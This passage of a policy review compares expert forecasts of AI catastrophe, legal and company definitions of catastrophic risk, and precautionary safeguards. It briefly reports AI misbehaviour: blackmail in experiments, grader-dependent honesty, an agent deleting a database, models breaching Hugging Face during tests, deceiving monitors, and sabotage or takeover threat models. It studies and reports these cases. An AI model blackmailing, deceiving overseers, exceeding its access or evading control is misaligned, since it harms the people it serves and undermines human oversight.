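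Results from the two kinds of experiment also differ in how well they predict the behaviour of later models. If a model gives attackers useful help, its successors will probably give at least as much unless their developers improve the safeguards. But a tendency to misbehave can rise or fall with each round of training. Claude's blackmail rate fell from as high as 96% to zero as the models became more capable, while in the promise-breaking experiment, more training made o3's honesty depend more on the grader.

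## What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers ask people to estimate the probability of catastrophe because trials and past incidents don't provide one. For roughly the same five years, one panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, while another put the chance of any AI-related catastrophe at 1% or less. The two panels used "catastrophe" to mean very different amounts of harm, and the definition affects both the size of the estimates and which risk ranks highest.

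### Catastrophic harm by 2030

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked on AI risk or governance, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

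| Risk | Participants with expertise in it | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is approximate because it comes from adding the reported fall of 8 points to the reported 9%.

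On these figures, misuse looks somewhat more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, but a purely financial loss can count as one. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, participants had to rate a risk by its worst effect on any of ten scales, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The top level for deaths covers everything from one million deaths to an "existential threat to humanity", so human extinction could rate no higher than a $100 billion loss.

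It is also unclear whether the harm had to come from a single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the outcome as an event, but the survey only asked how likely each level of harm was over five years. If all damage from ordinary cybercrime counted, the world would already be past the threshold, and an answer of 21% would be far too low, since cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year by the estimate that Anterola and colleagues used. Most participants were presumably thinking of one disaster, or only of the damage that AI adds, but the results don't show which.

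The "weapons and cyberattacks" category combines engineered pathogens with malware, autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives. Fears of a pandemic and of hackers shutting down the payment system would both raise the 21% figure, so nobody can tell how much of it reflects biological risk.

"Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with both other rows. It covers AI systems that are good at deception, hacking, weapons design and similar tasks, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a simple failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could belong under this heading or under weapons. The 9% for misalignment may therefore leave out some harm that participants expected from misaligned systems. Adding the rows together wouldn't fix this, because the same disaster could be counted in all three.

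Participants rated only the risks in their own fields, so different groups judged weapons and misalignment. Specialists may worry more than other people about the danger they study, and one group may have been more pessimistic than the other. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, also includes the figure for misalignment. But when all 272 participants could pick up to three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. The high rank of weapons and cyberattacks therefore doesn't depend only on the specialists.

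Mitigations cut both estimates by a little under half, so there is no sign that participants thought one risk was much easier to reduce than the other. This comparison is loose because the survey didn't specify any measures, and participants may have imagined quite different ones.

With mitigations in place, environmental harm from AI is also at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%, both above misalignment. That order makes sense for large harms of any kind within five years, but few people would rank electricity use or job losses above misalignment as possible causes of human extinction.

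Averages may also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found more of it about risks without a precedent, such as misalignment, than about those with one, such as cybercrime. In their comments, some participants doubted that an AI system could have goals of its own. Others thought such goals were unlikely but could lead to disaster very quickly.

### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

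The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful for comparing severities, because participants gave separate forecasts for catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods.

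Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI and nuclear weapons, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives those for engineered pathogens.

| Risk, by 2100 | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
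| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 80 for engineered pathogens. They rated AI as less than three times as likely as an engineered pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity, but 38 times as likely to kill everyone. They rated nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but much less likely than AI to cause extinction.

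This fits the earlier argument that a disease tends to leave isolated survivors, while an AI system could go on to pursue them, but the biorisk experts' answers do not. Their figures imply that a pathogen catastrophe has about a one-in-three chance of ending in extinction, slightly higher than the AI experts' one in four. Only seven biorisk experts answered these questions in the survey after the tournament, which is too few to settle the matter either way. Of the 14 who took part in the tournament, eight were graduate students, and the organizers had recruited partly from groups that study existential risk.

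Participants gave their forecasts about pathogens in one-off surveys, without debate or written explanations, because the tournament's funders worried that discussing how pathogens might kill everyone could produce dangerous ideas. They debated the AI forecasts for months. Hadshar reports that the sceptical teams stressed how hard it would be to reach the millions of people who live in very remote places, and argued that an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Teams on the other side answered that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

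The biorisk experts' other answers are hard to reconcile with a 1% chance of extinction. They expected two attacks by non-state groups with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, but their median forecast for attacks with more than 100,000 deaths was zero, both for non-state groups and for states. The extinction question ran to 2100, which may explain some of the difference. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that they may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. In the second case, part of the risk they counted as biological would be risk from misaligned AI.

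The AI question has the opposite problem because it covered any extinction that AI caused, so a terrorist's use of an obedient model and a takeover by a misaligned one could both count. The tournament therefore compares AI with pathogens, but its forecasts give little direct evidence of how misuse compares with misalignment.

Older estimates gave much higher figures for biology. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in 10 from misaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. These were personal judgements, and they covered outcomes besides extinction. A survey reported by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% from superintelligent AI and about 2% from disease. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Ord's one in 30 with a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie,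 which rated human extinction from an engineered pathogen as extremely unlikely but not impossible.

Ord's estimate of existential risk from AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. The experts' extinction estimates have the same ratio, although the AI estimate came from AI specialists and the pandemic estimate from biorisk specialists. The superforecasters' ratio is higher, mostly because they thought extinction by disease was so improbable.

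### Whose forecasts deserve more weight

Nobody can check the tournament's forecasts for 2100 yet, but some of its short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts and superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups expected slower progress on several well-known tests of language models than actually occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more.

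The superforecasters' low figures depended partly on their expecting slow AI progress. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, their median for extinction by AI before 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were asked to assume AGI would exist by 2070, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. People who now expect AGI much sooner than 2070 should probably take this into account when reading the original table.

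However, the participants who best predicted what the others would forecast were less worried about extinction from AI. The organizers rewarded these predictions because they couldn't reward accuracy about the distant future. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although that group contained only five AI experts. The top predictors may have had better judgement in general. They may also have known the other forecasters well, since superforecasters are a small community whose members often talk to one another.

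About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement regard existential risk as a top priority.

### Newer forecasts and the effect of the threshold

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the most recent large set of forecasts, from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It allows a more direct comparison than the other studies because the same panel considered two thresholds.

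The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' estimates depended on how fast AI develops up to 2030.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
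| Rapid progress: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts give a probability of 62% for 2050 when the threshold is 50 deaths, but roughly 1% to 5% when it is 800 million. Faster progress multiplies their estimate by about five, which is a smaller effect than that of changing the threshold.

It also changes the causes forecasters have in mind. For the smaller event, they most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, with transport accidents. Much of the 62% therefore covers failures and crimes that are not existential, including some events that involve neither misuse nor misalignment.

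Putting the surveys in order of severity shows how the leading risk changes.

| Threshold | Who answered | What ranks high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, ahead of deliberate weaponization |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm, by 2030 | Saeri and colleagues' experts | Dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), ahead of misalignment (about 17%) |
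| More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | Tournament superforecasters | Nuclear weapons (4%), AI (2.13%), engineered pathogens (0.8%) |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | Tournament superforecasters | AI (0.38%), nuclear weapons (0.074%), engineered pathogens (0.01%) |

Cyberattacks are prominent at the top of the table, where financial losses count, but are not listed separately at the bottom, where only deaths count. The studies differ in their dates, participants and lists of risks, so the table is not proof that severity alone causes the change in ranking. The ranking also changes between the two tournament rows, which avoid most of this problem because they share the same group of participants and the same deadline.

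Small differences in how a question is framed can change estimates even when the outcome is equally severe. *Extinction of the human species* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the framing, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The 2026 panel also forecast losses from ordinary cybercrime. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, with deepfakes and personalized deception among the main reasons. These annual totals combine a great many frauds and thefts, so they could keep growing for a long time without any single attack being catastrophic.

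### How much AI raises the risk of an epidemic

For biology, researchers have also asked how much difference AI makes to the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This death threshold is a tenth of Saeri and colleagues' and a tiny fraction of the tournament's.

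The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' figures therefore imply an annual risk of 1.5%. If that rate lasted for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14%, compared with 3% at 0.3% a year.

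A later survey gives some reason not to take them literally. The 77 people who forecast the results of the Boston laboratory trial for Parry and colleagues answered after o3 had reached that level. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, and they may have trusted safeguards more. Another possibility is that forecasters overreact to hypothetical milestones. Someone who expects a result in five years but is asked to imagine it next year may also imagine that everything else about AI is moving faster.

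When Parry and colleagues revealed the trial's disappointing results, the median risk forecast among the 65 people who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, nine raised them and 30 made no change. When asked to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with models, against 5% without, they gave a median of 0.7%. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory therefore only roughly doubled the original forecast of 0.3%, which is reasonable if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

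The medians make participants seem to agree more than they did. In the first round of that survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as much. Subject knowledge didn't obviously make forecasts more accurate. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with models to complete the trial's core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but the true figure was 5.2%. The groups were so small that chance could explain much of the difference between their forecasts.

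The estimates for "human-caused" events in Parry and colleagues' survey cover accidental laboratory leaks as well as misuse. An AI model that helps careless researchers do more dangerous work could raise the risk even if nobody intends harm.

The experts in the 2025 study were fairly hopeful about prevention. Their median forecast was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, if developers kept the weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody seems to have asked a panel on misalignment a comparable question about specific safeguards.

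### What leaders in the field would prioritize

People may rank risks one way by probability and another way when deciding where more effort should go. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees before the event. Fifty-nine attendees let the organizers publish their answers.

The survey's median estimate for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. That median is about eight times the tournament experts' estimate for extinction from AI and 66 times the superforecasters'. The gap is partly due to the question, which covered every cause and included disempowerment. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The gap is also partly due to who answered, and the survey offers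 no way to separate the two effects.

Respondents also scored whether each area should get more or less effort, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI systems to seize lasting power, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. This is political misuse rather than a biological or cyber attack. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14. That slightly negative score came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner tended to favour more work.

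Respondents were judging whether misalignment should get more resources than it already does, so a negative score is consistent with believing that it is the largest risk but that other work is more neglected. One respondent used similar reasoning about bioterrorism and wanted the community to spend less on it because national security agencies were likely to deal with it anyway.

One reader of the results objected that the organizers had invited people partly for ideas they already shared, circulated essays by prominent members arguing for more work on human takeover, and then reported agreement among "leaders and key thinkers". He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question about resources ambiguous, because some people might have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget. An organizer replied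 that attendees' own votes had made several of the essays prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

Other readers noted that people who expect AGI to be far away are unlikely to become leaders in AI safety, and that the survey mixed a few influential thinkers with many less influential ones. These objections considerably weaken the 25% figure as an estimate of the danger, but they matter less if the survey is read as a record of what this group wants. That record has some practical use because the group's members help decide where money and staff go.

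In the 2022 tournament, a broader group divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers and an imaginary $50 billion among the main risks. They had to allocate the $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything on those risks. Experts gave AI the largest share of each resource. So did superforecasters, except that after the tournament they gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but still gave AI the largest share of the $10,000. Hadshar suggests this may be because they considered AI underfunded.

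## How laws and company rules define catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before he signed SB 53.

The size of the harm is only half of the definition. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to that much harm in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

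- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

One term therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. Help with a weapon is misuse, while an unsupervised cyberattack could be either, because the definition applies whether a criminal launched the model or the model acted on its own aims. It also applies whether or not humanity could recover, so it covers a risk of 51 deaths as well as a risk of extinction.

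The law's definition covers a model's help with a biological weapon, however closely a person directs the model, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. A criminal who asks a model for advice and types the commands himself therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if he does $10 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify how much oversight is "meaningful". In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, the attackers automated 80–90% of the work, and lawyers could argue over whether the human share counted as meaningful oversight.

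Some hypothetical incidents show how the two halves of the definition work together.

| Incident | Is the harm large enough? | Does the model's role fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice releases a virus with expert-level help from a model, and 60 people die | Yes | Yes, as help with a weapon |
| Military hackers direct a model step by step and do 10 billion dollars of property damage | Yes | Probably not, because people oversee it |
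| Agents that nobody supervises carry out the same attack | Yes | Yes, as a cyberattack |
| A model escapes from a test and copies a company's database, with little damage | No | Yes, as evading control |
| Unsupervised agents steal 2 billion dollars through thousands of separate frauds | Probably not, because no single incident is large | Yes, as theft |

"Property" includes intangible property, so destroyed data and stolen money probably count. Lost sales are less certain to count, and a fall in a company's share price does not. Murder and theft normally require intent, and the definition leaves open how to establish a model's intent.

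### Exclusions and reporting

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. An answer that adds nothing to a textbook therefore doesn't count, which builds the idea of uplift into the law. A developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too. The exclusion may not cover clear instructions that a model assembles from forty separate papers, which is the kind of help that worries Nielsen.

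The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. The American military's lawful use of AI is therefore outside the definition, regardless of how many people die.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", and the law is stricter about loss of control than about misuse. Loss of control is reportable if it causes a single death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it. Biological misuse has no lower threshold of its own and is covered by a general clause about harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

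Under California's SB 53, theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap if a stolen model is as dangerous as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe, because the theft may happen long before anyone is hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. The amendments also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

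The low threshold makes more sense given how little the law requires. Large developers must publish a framework for how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the committee notes that the law sets no particular standard. SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definitions in California, New York and Illinois virtually identical, and all three include the same three routes to harm. New York originally used a different term, but lawmakers replaced it with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place heavier duties on developers with more than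 500 million dollars in annual revenue. They differ mainly in deadlines and checks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits of large developers | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

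The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Breaking a promise in a company's own published framework counts as a violation, which makes these promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers' compliance with the law, which makes it somewhat harder for them to rely on vague promises. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. However, the law doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

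The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that the safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

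The Code calls these risks "systemic" and sets no threshold for deaths or dollar losses. A developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and keeps adding safeguards until it is. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies should generally use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code requires more than California does, because a company must justify the level of risk as well as describe it, but it gives companies more freedom to decide how much risk is too much. It also gives manipulation, which no American definition names, the same standing as biological weapons.

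"Loss of control" appears in SB 53, the EU Code and several company policies, but Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of it. The three state laws don't define the term. The Replit agent that deleted a database arguably evaded its user's control, as would a system that copied itself onto thousands of computers and resisted every attempt to remove it. The American laws distinguish these two cases only by the amount of harm.

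### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as in effect from July, uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms than the state laws do. Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it gives no number of deaths. According to a footnote, the company deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. An incident could therefore count as catastrophic in Anthropic's filings to California but not under its own policy.

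Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic says that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide.

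The policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, which fits Amodei's view that they are much less likely to kill people on a large scale. But its threshold for automated research also covers them. If a model can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff at a comparable cost, or sharply accelerate AI progress, the policy recommends that developers show that no user has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, including through hacking.

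The test for accelerated progress requires the rate of progress to double, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the overall improvement is ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences than it once did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will set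 the pace. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both thresholds are far higher than California's, though harm on this scale would still fall far short of extinction. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. For biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices make a known threat.

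OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI and California therefore both emphasize autonomy when they define the cyber danger. A capability threshold is useful here because a model that can attack alone can usually help a human attacker too, and OpenAI has to add safeguards in either case.

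The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, as well as levels for misalignment. It refers to severe harm without specifying a number of deaths.

| Rules | Size of harm | Biological route | Cyber route | Loss-of-control route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or 1 billion dollars of property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a weapon | An attack without meaningful human oversight | The model evades its developer or user |
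| EU Code | No fixed number | CBRN threats | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilized global systems | Help for people with basic training; replacement of scarce specialists | No separate threshold | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Help for novices with known threats; higher level for new threats | Higher level for finding and exploiting flaws in well-protected systems unaided | No separate threshold; tracks AI self-improvement |
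| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe" harm | Help for attackers with limited resources | Help with high-impact attacks | Enough reasoning and stealth to undermine human control |

### Whether misalignment has a comparable threshold

Laws and company rules can define a biological threshold by how much a model adds to what a certain kind of person could do without it. Misalignment is harder to define this way because the danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

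Anthropic defines its misalignment threshold by describing a situation. It applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide its actions. It must also be plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. "Moderate" and "plausible" are much less exact than criteria such as an undergraduate science degree or a few hundred specialists. But the threshold mentions irreversibility, so it comes closer to the idea of existential risk than any of the state laws do.

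The safeguards follow from an argument about the whole situation rather than from a single test result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes that argument for its models in eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unknown misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If a model lacks strong covert abilities, its hidden aims matter less because it could not act on them unnoticed. The report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

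Google DeepMind tries to define levels of model ability. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company proposes to respond with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when that monitoring is no longer enough. The levels measure only ability, so a model with no inclination to undermine human control could reach both.

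OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for misalignment itself. It lists related problems, such as a model deliberately doing badly in tests or undermining its safeguards, as subjects for further research. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. The company can apply these measures without first deciding that a model is misaligned, which may be sensible when a model can hide the evidence. However, without a threshold, outsiders have no fixed point at which they can say the company should have done more.

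### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

The first important uses of these thresholds came before anyone had shown that a model crossed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called ASL-3, aimed mainly at CBRN weapons. The company had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters on dangerous requests and answers and tighter security for the weights. In July OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

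Eight days before its decision, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In the policy's change log, Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. For its threshold on automated research, it expected the danger to come mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Anthropic therefore decided which protections were worth requiring based on the likely cause of harm. Its reasoning about biological danger is weaker if a thief publishes the weights, because anyone can then get an unguarded copy.

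Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which used models from this period, was inconclusive. It could not rule out a large benefit to novices, so it does not show that the companies acted too soon. A company that waited for proof could have sold an unguarded model for months while the trial ran. Legitimate biologists bore part of the burden of acting early, because the filters sometimes block their questions.

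OpenAI used the same reasoning for cyberattacks in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after early tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

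By then OpenAI had already decided that the framework needed replacing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's concern to the possible Critical rating and the breach of Hugging Face by models under test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Astra was not involved in the breach. Other models caused it during a test, before any customer could misuse them, so safeguards that start at release would have come too late.

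## How the labels shape policy priorities

Legal definitions of catastrophic risk change what companies do because they determine which incidents companies must report. Other labels don't require anyone to act differently, as when a government renames an institute or a chief executive calls a danger existential. Labels also tend to change at the same time as staff, leaders or political goals, so a shift in priorities after a renaming may have another cause.

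### The institutes that dropped the word "safety"

On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". The examples were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

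The government also maintained that little was changing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quoted Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". He told Parliament that the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, however, called the rebrand a significant change of mission and described an institute now dedicated to countering cyber threats.

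Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that the institute might limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. People usually use "safety" when something, such as an aircraft, might be faulty, and "security" when they fear an attack. A malfunction in an AI system running a power grid has no perpetrator, so an institute that took its new name literally might overlook it. The article compared this to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the plane is safe.

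Despite its new name, the institute has so far continued to work on misalignment as well as misuse. Kyle's letter ended by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's first grant programme under the new name offered up to £200,000 for research that included oversight and control of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique of misalignment experiments at the institute. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, mentions a more recent report from the institute in which an Anthropic model took on "multiple fake identities", a finding about the model's own conduct.

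The clearest changes were therefore the new crime team and the exclusion of bias. Kyle could have made both under the old name. It is harder to know whether the institute would have done even more work on misalignment if it had remained a safety institute.

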